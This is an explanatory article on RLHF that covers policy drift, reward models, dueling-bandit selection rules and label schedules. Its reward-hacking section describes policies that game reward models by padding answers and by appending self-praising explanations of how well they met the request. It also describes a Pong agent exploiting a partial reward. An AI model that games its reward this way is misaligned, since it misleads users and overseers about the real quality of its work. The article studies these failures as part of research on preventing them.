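# Choosing Which Human Comparisons to Request as a Policy Drifts During RLHF

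## How human comparisons train a model, and why the policy drifts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and thousands of these choices guide the training. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula. A chess program can train on wins and losses, but a news summary has no such measure of success. Most people can pick the better of two summaries far more easily than they can write an ideal one.

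Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its current form. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by having contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractors spent three to five seconds on each pair, and their feedback covered less than 1% of what the agents did. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and it became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several training stages that follow pretraining on raw text. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, now have their own stage, in which automatic checks provide the reward. RLHF is used mainly for style and other qualities that only a reader can judge.

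### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. It usually starts as a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples of good answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes three steps that developers then repeat.

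Developers begin by sampling two responses to each of many prompts and asking a labeler which response in each pair is better. A prompt with its two responses is a comparison, the labeler's answer is a label, and a labeling budget is a number of labels. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score, so that its scores agree with the labels. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a number. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones slightly more probable.

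People take no part in that last step, which is why the method is affordable. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trained some of their summarising policies on 300,000 samples without buying any labels beyond the original set.

The loop can then repeat with responses from the changed policy. Many published experiments run the loop only once, with labels only on the starting model's responses. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, all three steps ran at the same time, so new comparisons of the current policy's outputs kept arriving.

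### From comparisons to scores

To turn choices into scores, RLHF borrows a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(a) for the reward of response a and r(b) for the reward of response b. The probability that a labeler picks a is then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) - r(a)))

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a is preferred is 50%. A gap of 1 in a's favour raises it to 1 / (1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to predict who wins.

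The formula uses only the gap between the two responses' rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between responses' rewards, never the reward of a single response. Adding 10 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities match the labels as well as possible. Each label pushes the predicted gap toward the labeler's choice, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gave the other choice. If the model predicts 95% for a, the push is 0.05 when the labeler picks a and 0.95 when the labeler picks b. A label that confirms a confident prediction therefore changes very little, but it costs as much as any other label.

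At large gaps the formula predicts near certainty, but people are less reliable than that. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, however obvious the choice. A gap of 3 then gives about 91%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

### Why training leaves the labeled responses behind

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it could end up almost anywhere, so developers charge it for moving. The price depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response distribution has moved from that of its starting point. To compute it, take responses from the current policy, ask how many times more probable each has become than it was at the start, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Training then maximises

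average reward - β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where β sets the price of movement. A high β keeps the policy close to home. Without any penalty, Casper and colleagues note, language models in this kind of training often end up producing nonsense.

The penalty limits how far the policy should move, but the policy can still move a long way. Liu and colleagues derive that, under the best policy for this objective, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward / β). Because the reward is in an exponent, rare responses can become common very quickly as their reward increases. Suppose one kind of response makes up 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's output, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. At the optimum, its share is about 13% with β = 1 and about 96% with β = 0.5. Real training runs stop short of the optimum,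 but they move in this direction. Policy drift is the resulting change in the distribution of the policy's responses during training.

A set of 1,000 comparisons from the starting policy contains 2,000 responses, and about two of them are of the rare kind. The reward model bases the 5-point lead on those two examples and on whatever it extrapolates from other responses. The lead may be right, but the exponent multiplies any error in a score along with the rest of it. As a result, the kinds of response that the reward model overrates, by chance or systematically, gain share, and the kinds that it underrates disappear. Casper and colleagues say that the reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

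More labels on the starting policy's responses do not necessarily help. Ackermann and colleagues show that if the reward model cannot represent human judgment exactly, the parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses generally differ from those that best fit the current policy's responses, even with unlimited labels from the starting policy. In their toy problem, an action is a point on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model quickly became less accurate on the current policy's actions, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Four units are far too few for the task, so the speed of that decline does not indicate how quickly accuracy would fall in language models. Large networks have the same problem for a simpler reason. Any affordable set of labels contains few examples of the kinds of responses the starting policy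 rarely produced.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting the reward model's errors to get a higher score without producing responses that people prefer. Researchers also call it overoptimisation, and it follows a regular enough pattern that they have fitted curves to it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks the exploitation of style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It reports that raters often struggle to check complicated answers and take length as a sign of thoroughness. As a result, longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred responses in preference data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports. A reward model fitted to that data can end up scoring responses higher for length itself, which encourages the policy to pad its answers.

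*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this favours. A plain answer about the benefits of regular exercise mentions the heart, the muscles and stress in 10 words, while a padded version takes 41 words to make much the same points. Suppose that labelers would split evenly between the two, but the reward model scores the padded one 1 point higher. The model then predicts that labelers would prefer the padded answer 73% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. With β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy amplifies this seemingly modest error, multiplying the odds of padding by about 7. A policy that began with an even mix would end up padding 88% of the time without making readers any better off.

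Something close to this happened at Alibaba, where Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a creative-writing model against a conventional reward model fitted to about 200,000 preference pairs. The policy began appending explanations of how well it had met the user's request. These made up 22% of its average response, against about 4% for a model they trained with a different kind of reward. The training algorithm also differed, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. Some early responses from the first model were unreadable, yet it outscored the other on a public writing benchmark.

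Developers now curate data to counter length bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models built to avoid favouring long answers can score short wrong answers above correct ones. The errors a policy learns to exploit depend on the labels used to train its reward model, so checking for a fixed list of known biases offers little protection.

### Training without a separate reward model

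Several experiments on choosing comparisons use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labels. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express rewards in terms of that policy's probabilities. A response's reward equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so the shared term cancels.

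So the policy can serve as its own reward model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of response a and halved that of response b. With β = 1, the implied reward gap is the logarithm of 4, and the implied chance that a labeler picks a is 80%. DPO adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels. This eliminates the separate reward network and the reinforcement-learning step, but the policy still drifts, because its responses change during training while the labels describe the old ones. Developers who want fresh comparisons have to pause training, sample from the new policy and ask people to compare the new responses.

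### What a fixed budget forces developers to decide

Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of a judgment from an AI model at less than a cent. Candidate pairs cost almost nothing to generate. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, so 10,000 prompts make 280,000, and no one will pay to have most of them labeled.

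Developers therefore have to decide whether to buy all the labels before training or save some of the budget to label outputs from the policy that training produces. Casper and colleagues say developers usually collect new labels after a certain number of training steps. They describe the interval as a compromise, because very short intervals waste information in the labels already bought, while long ones let the policy drift toward outputs where the reward model is unreliable.

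They also have to decide which models supply the responses. The standard advice is to keep comparisons on-policy, using responses from the current policy or one very close to it. Lambert endorses this advice and adds that the need for it "is not well documented". An older checkpoint or a different model may write responses that the current policy would rarely produce. Comparing these responses could be a waste, but it could also be an advantage, since a better policy might produce them often.

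A selection rule chooses which pairs of responses people compare from a candidate pool, the set of responses available for labeling. The baseline is to choose pairs at random. Other rules choose pairs whose outcome the reward model cannot predict, pairs on which several reward models disagree, or pairs that differ from those already labeled.

These decisions are hard to separate in practice. A clever selection rule applied to last month's responses may use up the comparison budget on mistakes the policy no longer makes.

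### Simulated labelers

Testing any such rule properly means running the whole loop several times, with new labels each time, and then doing the same for random choice. Few research groups can afford that, so most experiments replace the human labelers with models. Some use a gold reward model, which is a larger reward model whose answers train a smaller one. Researchers treat the gold score as the true measure of quality, so they can track quality throughout training. Other experiments use a general-purpose AI model as the judge. Ackermann and colleagues did both. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and the final verdicts in their main experiments, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano supplied them in another.

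Simulated labelers are usually too consistent. The one that Christiano and colleagues ran alongside their human contractors always picked the clip with the higher true reward. In three language-model projects that Casper and colleagues cite, human labelers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. This difference in consistency matters most for rules that seek out close calls. A gold model that always picks its higher-scoring response is as consistent on close calls as on easy ones, whereas a person's answer to a close call may be little better than chance. Experiments that use such a model as the labeler therefore probably overstate the savings from these rules.

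The other difficulty is bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and that AI labels are the reverse. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the more flattering of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. Across the five biases tested, models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The human sample was small, with 100 pairs per bias and three judgments per pair, but sampling error is unlikely to explain so wide a gap on flattery. If the gold model overrates flattery or padding, it will give higher scores to a policy that learns to flatter and pad, and an experiment on reward hacking will miss behaviour that human readers would have complained about.

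## What changes during training and what stays fixed

Old labels can lose their value in two ways. People may change their minds, so that a labeler who preferred response a to response b last year would pick b today, which makes the old label wrong. Or people may judge as before while the policy stops writing anything like a or b. The old label is then still correct, but it may have little bearing on what the policy now writes.

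The chance that a particular comparison and its outcome enter the dataset has separate factors for people and policy:

P(prompt) × π(a) × π(b) × P(a beats b)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy assigns to response a. Policy drift changes the two middle factors but not the last one.

Bandit theory is the natural source of advice on choosing comparisons, but its extensive work on change mostly concerns the last factor, and its usual remedy is to forget old results. Under policy drift, this would discard labels that are still true.

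### Dueling bandits and regret

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the result of that pick. In a dueling bandit, it picks two options each round and observes only which one won. The standard version has K options and a fixed table, unknown to the learner, of how often each option beats each of the others. The best option is usually defined as the Condorcet winner, which beats every other option more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the option with the highest reward.

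Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which measures how much worse its picks were than the best option:

regret of one comparison = (P(best beats a) + P(best beats b) - 1) / 2

If the best option beats a 90% of the time and b 70% of the time, comparing a with b gives a regret of 0.3. Comparing the best option with itself gives zero regret, because both probabilities are then 50%. Total regret is the sum over all T rounds.

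A contextual dueling bandit is a dueling bandit in which the learner sees a situation, called the context, before it picks two options to compare. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes language-model training this way, with the prompt as the context, the possible responses as the options, and the labeler choosing the winner.

A changing set of options is normal in this setting. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) studies a learner that receives a new set of K items each round, drawn at random from a possibly infinite collection, and must compete with the best item in that set. The learner can do this because the items have measurable features and one fixed rule maps features to rewards, so a comparison between two items also gives evidence about items it has never seen.

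The bandit results that apply best to policy drift are those for contextual bandits with fixed preferences, though the fit is imperfect. In Saha's setting, the candidate sets come from outside the learning process, whereas in RLHF the labels shape the policy, which then generates the next set. A learner can also have zero regret by always finding the best available response, even if the policy never generates a good one.

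### Two rules for picking a pair

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, handles uncertainty by chance. The learner draws one guess at random from its current beliefs and acts as though the guess were true, so an option with an uncertain record sometimes comes out on top and gets a trial. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, apply this to both members of a pair. Their algorithm counts the wins in every pairing, and each round goes as follows:

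1. For every pairing, compute an optimistic win rate, which is the observed rate plus a margin that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Keep only the options that beat the most others on these optimistic figures.
2. For every pairing, draw a win probability at random from the distribution that the counts support. If a has beaten b in 3 of 4 comparisons, about 19% of draws put its chance below one half. If it has won 30 of 40, fewer than 1 in 1,000 do.
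3. Among the options kept, pick the one that beats the most others under these draws.
4. Draw new probabilities for each option's chance of beating that pick, leaving out options that almost certainly beat it. The highest draw determines the opponent. The pick's chance against itself counts as one half, so it becomes its own opponent if every other draw is lower.
5. Run the comparison and update the counts.

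Wu and Liu prove that, with K options and T comparisons, total regret grows no faster than K² log T. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 therefore raises this bound by only a quarter. The proof assumes that preferences never change and that no two options are evenly matched. A survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), adds that the basic algorithm tends to explore every potential winner, so its regret grows with the number of winners. This is a drawback for language models, since most prompts have many answers of about equal quality.

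The table of counts is a bigger obstacle, because the same two responses almost never come up twice and nearly every count would stay at zero or one. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) reports that an earlier Thompson-sampling approach cannot be adapted to contextual problems with linear rewards, and develops a different algorithm for them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a looser adaptation for language models. It replaces the counts with a lower and an upper estimate of each response's reward, draws a score for each response from that range, and picks the response with the highest score. To choose the second response, it redraws the scores until a different response scores highest, or picks one at random if none does after a set number of tries.

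MaxMinLCB, introduced in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024), replaces the table with a model that predicts a win probability and a margin of error for any pair of options, including pairs the learner has never compared. The algorithm first drops any option whose optimistic win probability (the prediction plus the margin) is below one half against some rival. For each remaining option, it finds the opponent against which the option's pessimistic win probability (the prediction minus the margin) is lowest. It then picks the option whose lowest pessimistic probability is highest and compares it with that opponent. It refits the model with the result and repeats the process.

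Suppose the model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, give or take 20 points, and beats C 74% of the time, give or take 10. C's chance of beating A is at most 36%, so C drops out. A's worst-case chance of beating B is 40%, while B's worst-case chance of beating A is 20%, so the algorithm picks A and asks the labeler to compare it with B. Once the margins narrow enough that A's worst-case chance against B exceeds 50%, A's toughest opponent is A itself, because its chance against itself is always 50%.

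Pásztor and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the average regret per comparison falls toward zero. The bound depends on how complicated the reward function can be and does not include K. They also explain how to add prompts as contexts. They compared six algorithms in eight tests, seven on standard mathematical functions and one on Yelp restaurant ratings, and MaxMinLCB had the lowest regret in four of the eight. None of the tests involved training a language model.

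### Low regret does not mean an accurate reward model

Both algorithms in their original form end up comparing the best option with itself. Wu and Liu point out that a good dueling-bandit algorithm has to reach that point, even though such a comparison yields no information. This is ideal for a search engine serving real users, because everyone gets the best results, but a developer who pays for the label learns nothing from it. This is presumably why *ActiveUltraFeedback* requires two different responses.

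The conflict starts well before that point. Pásztor and colleagues tested MaxMinLCB against other algorithms, including MaxInP, which picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome among options that could still be best. MaxInP had the highest regret, or tied for the highest, in seven of the eight tests. On the Yelp data, its regret was 409, compared with 175 for MaxMinLCB. These figures measure how good the compared restaurants were, not how well each algorithm learned people's tastes, and MaxInP may well have learned more from comparing worse restaurants.

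Liu, Chen and colleagues distinguish two situations. When a deployed chatbot asks its users to compare two replies, both replies should be good, so total regret is the right measure. When paid annotators do the comparing, the quality of the replies they read does not matter as long as the final policy is good. Most of the labels considered here come from paid annotators, so a guarantee of low regret is not in itself a reason to use a selection rule. This does not mean that the most uncertain pairs are the best ones to label, and they were not in the language-model tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues.

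To find the best response, a learner only has to establish that the others are worse. An accurate reward model must also capture how much worse they are. RLHF requires this accuracy because training amplifies errors in the scores, even when the model ranks the best response correctly.

Regret-minimising rules correct some of these errors, because an overrated response looks promising and the rule soon sends it to a labeler. But the rule can only send responses that are in the candidate pool, and reinforcement learning finds overrated responses that are not yet in it.

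### What bandit theory offers when preferences change

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) lets the table of win probabilities change from round to round. It measures dynamic regret, which compares each pick with the best option in that round.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example of why a fixed standard is too lenient. One of two options wins every comparison in the first 5,000 rounds, and the other wins every comparison in the next 5,000. A learner that chooses the early winner in all 10,000 rounds has no total regret relative to always choosing either option, because its gains and losses cancel. Its dynamic regret is 0.5 in each of the last 5,000 rounds, or 2,500 in total.

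For abrupt changes, Saha and Gupta prove a bound on dynamic regret of order

√(SKT)

where S is the number of changes, counting the start as one. For gradual change they add up the largest shift in any win probability from each round to the next and call the total V. The bound is then of order

V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

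With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and S = 5, the first bound is √500,000, or about 707, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the factor S it would be about 316, so change slightly more than doubles the bound. The 707 figure assumes S is known in advance; otherwise, the guarantee weakens to S√(KT), or about 1,581. On the gradual measure, a shift of 0.01 percentage points per round adds up to V = 1 and gives a bound of 1,000.

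The algorithm behind these bounds runs two copies of a learner against each other. Each copy keeps a weight for every option and raises the weights of options that seem to win. After each round, it also adds a small share of the total weight to every option, so an option that lost badly in the past can still recover if preferences turn in its favour.

ANACONDA does not need to know the number of changes in advance, and it counts a change only when the best option changes. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options in which the two inferior ones take turns beating each other. The table changes every round, but the best option stays the same, so they count no changes. Their algorithm compares random pairs from a set of good options and eliminates those that accumulate too many losses. It occasionally retries eliminated options, and it restarts when no good options remain. They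 state a bound of order √(ST), where S is now the number of times the best option changes. The stated bound omits K, although the elimination rule depends on it, so it cannot be compared directly with the 707. They also assume that every round has a Condorcet winner.

When only the policy drifts, the win probability for any given pair of responses stays the same. The number of changes and V are therefore both zero, and a method that sacrifices performance to adapt to changes does so for no benefit.

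### When to discount old labels

Remedies from bandit research include sliding windows, which keep only recent data; restarts, which discard all earlier data; and discounting, which gives results less weight as they age. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies discounting to DPO. Its method, NS-DPO, multiplies the influence of each label by γ raised to the power of the label's age. With γ = 0.95, a label 14 time steps old counts for about half as much as a new one, and a label 50 steps old for about 8%.

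Their theory includes a formula for setting γ:

γ = 1 - √(B / (dT))

B is a limit on how far the true preferences move in total, d is the number of parameters, and T is the number of time steps. If preferences do not move, B is zero and γ is 1, so every label gets full weight and the method becomes ordinary DPO. The formula does not include the policy's movement.

Discarding old labels that are still correct makes the reward model less precise. Suppose a developer buys 2,000 labels in each of five rounds and keeps only the latest round. If all 10,000 labels were equally informative, discarding the other 8,000 would make the reward model's error bars about 2.2 times as wide. The loss is usually smaller, because labels on an earlier policy's responses tend to be less informative about the current policy. But those labels may be the only evidence against habits that the policy has dropped and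 could pick up again.

One result from Son and colleagues seems to contradict this, but their experiment did not test policy drift. On a dataset with constant preferences, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO even though its discounting reduced the combined weight of 10,000 labels to about 2,000. They had assigned the comparisons to time steps at random, so the recent labels covered the same kinds of response as the old ones, and discounting the old ones did little harm. Under policy drift, the recent labels cover only recent kinds of response.

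Discounting older comparisons does make sense when the judgments themselves change. A developer may rewrite the labeling guidelines to penalise flattery, or replace general contractors with doctors. Son and colleagues also mention new information and cultural trends as causes. In one experiment, they labeled earlier time steps with one reward model and later ones with another. When the two models disagreed on nearly all pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignore time. When they disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, it did about as well as DPO. A guideline revision that reverses one judgment in ten is a much smaller change, and probably does not justify discounting all the earlier comparisons.

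Labelers who have grown used to good answers may become harder to please. If they mark every response down by the same amount, the gaps between responses stay the same, and so do the comparisons. Uneven increases in standards are a problem because they can change which response wins. For instance, once every response is fluent, labelers may start to care more about accuracy, and a polished answer with a mistake may lose a comparison it used to win.

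A developer can tell which kind of change is under way by sending some old comparisons to labelers again. If the new answers agree with the old ones about as often as repeated judgments usually do, preferences have not moved much, and the old labels can stay at full weight. A few hundred repeats should be enough to detect a drop in agreement of about ten percentage points. Repeats come out of the same budget as new comparisons, so it makes sense to request them mainly when the guidelines or the workforce have changed.

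### When the reward model is too simple

So far the argument has assumed that one reward model can fit all the labels, old and new. If it cannot, its scores depend on which responses it was trained on, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Suppose readers prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model's score can only be a linear function of length. The starting policy writes between 100 and 250 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upward. Training then lengthens the policy's answers to 400 or 500 words, where the best-fitting line would slope downward. Another million labels on short answers would only estimate the upward slope more precisely. Ackermann and colleagues prove this inconsistency in general form.

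Their remedy is importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for training on one distribution and using the model on another. Each old label gets the weight

π_now(a) × π_now(b) / (π_start(a) × π_start(b))

If training has doubled the probability of response a and tripled that of response b, the label comparing them counts six times as much. If training has made each response ten times less likely, the label counts one hundredth as much. A label's weight does not depend on its age, so even one from the first day of the project can gain weight. The probability that labelers prefer a to b, P(a beats b), cancels out of the ratio because it has not changed. If people's preferences had also changed, the correction would give more weight to some outdated judgments.

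In principle, this lets the old labels serve the new policy without collecting more, but the weights become very uneven. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so small changes at each token multiply into enormous ratios, and a few labels can outweigh all the others. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes four times as many labels.

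The main language-model experiments use weights raised to the power of 0.001 to keep them from becoming extreme. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the labels count almost equally, and the proof for exact weights no longer applies.

The full method works in stages, each of which trains the policy on 100,000 samples and then refits the reward model with the weights. Each new stage also measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. After three stages on a summarising task, the gold reward model scored a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary PPO. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79.8% and 64.9%, with a related algorithm in place of PPO. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 percentage points.

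Most of the improvement seems to come from moving the reference point for the KL penalty. In a separate run of the 1-billion-parameter experiment, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4 points or so would come from the reweighted reward model, but each version was run only once, and results in the main experiment varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. The mathematical inconsistency is real, but these experiments are weak evidence that reweighting old labels does much to correct it in practice.

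### Models that judge pairs directly

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts which one people would prefer. They argue that its predictions depend much less on which policy supplied the training responses than a reward model's do.

One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows why. There are three responses, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about every other pairing. Across the whole population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two thirds of the time.

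No set of scores can reproduce this circle of preferences. If the policy writes all three responses equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores. If the policy stops writing the third response, the best fit to the remaining comparisons scores the second above the first by ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap between these two changes because the third disappeared. A larger network would not help, because each response would still get a single score. A preference model can instead learn the two-thirds probability for each pairing, which stays correct whatever else the policy writes.

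Munos and colleagues conclude that developers can keep a preference model from one round of training to the next and add new labels to it, but would have to relearn a reward model completely. The claim about reward models is too strong when preferences follow single scores and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them. The best fit is then also the same, up to a constant, for every policy that can write all the responses.

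They also assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern of preferences. They acknowledge that with a finite budget, a preference model's accuracy still depends on how many labels it has for the kind of response being compared. If the policy starts producing responses that no labeler has seen, a preference model has to extrapolate, just as a reward model does.

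## Deciding when to spend the labels

A developer who uses the whole label budget before training the policy has no labels left for the responses that appear later. But holding back most of the budget leaves the initial reward model poorly fitted, which may steer the policy badly from the start.

### Three timetables

Developers can buy all the labels before training, buy them in rounds between training runs, or keep labelers working while the policy trains.

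| Timetable | Retraining | Waiting | Labeler logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before training | One reward model, one policy | One wait, before training starts | A single job, with time to check answers and replace careless workers |
| Rounds | A new reward model and usually a new policy each round | Training stops while labelers work | Several separate jobs, each with time for checks |
| Continuous stream | Frequent reward-model updates within one policy run | Training pauses whenever labels run late | Labelers on call throughout, with checks that must keep pace with training |

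Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that shorter rounds help more but require training more models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari training run at about $25 and the wages for 5,000 labels at about $36, so one more run cost as much as roughly 3,500 labels. Each text comparison now costs far more, so extra training runs are better value than they were, at least for small models.

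### When all the labels come first

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues normally collected a quarter of the labels on the behaviour of an untrained policy. They collected the rest during training, at a rate that halved after the first 2 million time steps. This gave them a usable reward model at the start and left labels for behaviour that appeared later.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether later labels mattered by training agents with every label gathered at the beginning. The robot results were averaged over five runs with 700 simulated labels per task, and the Atari results over three runs with about 5,000 per game. These agents did poorly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced strange behaviour. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes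 learned to avoid losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed few won points. The simulated labeler made no mistakes, which rules out bad labels as the cause. But Pong is an extreme case of policy drift because the agent began by moving at random. A language model starts out writing sensible answers, so early labels should stay useful for longer.

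In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough influence on it. Weighting new labels more heavily would have achieved this without discarding old labels that were still correct.

### A schedule that slows down

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied continuous collection to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their labelers picked the best of four responses instead of two. The number of labels that had to be in hand before training episode n was

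l(n) = N0 + (N - N0) × (1 - (1 - n/M)²)

N is the total number of labels, N0 is the number collected before training, and M is the number of training episodes, in each of which the policy writes one response. If N is 10,000 and N0 is 2,000, the running total, including those first 2,000, should reach 5,500 labels a quarter of the way through training, 8,000 halfway and 9,500 at three quarters. With M at 2 million, the value used in the paper, that is about 8 new labels per 1,000 episodes at the start, 4 at the halfway point and almost none at the end. If N0 equals N, all the labels are collected before training.

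Training paused if labeling fell behind schedule. After the initial fit, the reward model was retrained 19 times at equal intervals in the label count, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. Because labels arrive fastest early on, about three quarters of the retraining in this example would fall in the first half of the run.

Theory also supports buying some labels up front. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) studies a learner that has a set of existing comparisons and a limited budget for new ones. It finds that the existing comparisons lower simple regret, which is how far the learner's final choice falls short of the best one.

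### Does continuous collection pay off?

In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the benefit of collecting labels throughout training, rather than all beforehand, depended on the task. In two style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction so that it was cheerful or vividly descriptive. With 5,000 labels each, people preferred the model trained with continuous labeling 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. In the summarizing tasks, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred it 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style may need very little data, since 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000.

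The gap on summaries may be partly due to chance. On Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels should not make a model worse, so these figures can apparently vary by ten points or more between training runs. An advantage of similar size on both datasets is better evidence than either figure alone. Repeating the runs would also have helped, but doing so with human labelers would have been expensive.

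It is also unclear how good the winning summaries were. The continuously labeled models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers did not notice this during the experiment, and they say continuous labeling made quality control harder.

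Collecting labels during policy training also caused practical problems. A bug in labeling, reward modeling or policy training stopped all three. By the time the researchers identified a careless worker, training might already have used that worker's answers. The labeling company, Scale AI, tested workers with hidden questions that had known answers, but it had written these questions using responses from the starting policy. As the policy changed, the test questions began to look different from the real ones.

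Uneven labeling schedules also cause problems. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot that made irregular progress when one contractor departed from the usual schedule. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in rounds was the right compromise, because each round can take as long as the quality checks require.

### Front-loading and back-loading

As long as labeling continues throughout training, the schedule seems to matter little. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared three schedules with the same total number of labels. One kept every session the same size, another started with sessions twice that size and shrank them, and the third started with sessions half that size and expanded them. They ran each schedule ten times, using a simulated labeler that always chose the clip with the higher true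 reward. In most environments, neither uneven schedule brought a big gain.

This is consistent with the Pong result, because all three schedules kept requesting labels as the policy changed. The training algorithm, PEBBLE, also has the robot practise varied movements before requesting any labels, so the first clips were probably more informative than clips of an agent moving at random. That would make the timing of the labels less important. The experiment did not include labelers who make mistakes.

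### Rounds aimed at high-scoring responses

Anthropic collected labels in rounds for an early chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a cycle they repeated roughly weekly for about five weeks. They trained the best policy they could, then had crowdworkers chat with it and choose the better of two replies at each turn. They combined the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on both.

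*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes collecting labels on high-scoring responses, where the reward model was less reliable. The paper attributes this unreliability to a lack of data. A policy trained to raise the score writes many high-scoring responses, so labeling its output supplies the missing data. Because RLHF also makes a policy's responses less varied, the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

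Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with the weekly rounds to ones trained without them. But Bai and colleagues caution that the new models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and its quality probably improved.

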